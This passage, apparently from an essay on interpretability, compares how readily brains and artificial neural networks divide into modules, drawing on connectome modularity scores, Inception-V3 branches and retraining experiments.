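Branches that designers build into a network can also look like learned modules, which Filan and colleagues suspected was happening in Inception-V3. The separate experts in some large language models could cause the same problem, since units in different experts have no direct connections within a layer. But designers may have chosen the branches because they help, and training may give each branch its own function, so a module that comes from the architecture can still be useful for interpretation.

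A convolutional network shares weights by reusing each filter at every position, so its units are rather like many copies of one cell type. The result therefore depends on how the researcher draws the graph. A graph with one node per filter contains no distances. If the graph instead has a separate node for each position, the filters connect only nearby positions, and modules can appear for the same reason as in the chain of 200 nodes.

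### Are brains easier to divide?

Liu and colleagues describe brains as remarkably modular in contrast to artificial networks, and Qian and colleagues write that artificial networks appear to mix all their processing. If they are right, neuroscientists may have worse data than AI interpretability researchers but study networks that are easier to divide into modules.

Some of the earlier results support this. Emmons's ten communities in the worm have a modularity of 0.517. With ten groups, at least 10% of the connection weight is expected to fall inside them, so at least 62% must actually lie inside and at most 38% leaves. In Filan and colleagues' ordinary MNIST networks, about 84% of a group's weight left it, but in Inception-V3 only about 24% did. We can't tell from raw scores which system is easier to divide, because distance reduces the share of weight leaving groups in the worm, and branches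 reduce it in Inception-V3. The scores also measure only wiring, and the worm's wiring groups matched its signalling groups poorly.

The case for AI networks rests on full access to their internals and the ability to retrain them. Researchers have only a few complete worm connectomes, but anyone who can afford the training can produce dozens of networks that differ only in their random starting weights, then check which modules recur. When Liu and colleagues retrained networks on the clock-arithmetic task from new starting weights, the wiring varied, but the number of modules was usually odd and a pattern of three units feeding one kept appearing. Even random changes of about a millionth to the starting weights altered the later connections. A researcher with only one of those networks could easily have mistaken accidental details for necessary ones. However, repeated training is far too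 expensive for the largest language models.

Access to a network's internals helps more with testing a proposed module than with finding one. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that understanding a neural system requires knowing what problem it solves, what algorithm it uses, and how its parts carry out that algorithm. They say much interpretability research has concentrated on the parts. Knowing every weight doesn't by itself reveal the problem or the algorithm, and more precise measurement won't create useful boundaries in a network that has none.

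Wiring modules are probably easier to find in brains than in AI networks, because location, cell type and inherited structure all help neuroscientists propose sensible groups. For interpretability as a whole, access to the network may well matter more than these clues, because AI researchers don't have to begin with wiring modules. They can look for features or causal effects instead, and test far more of their guesses than neuroscientists can.
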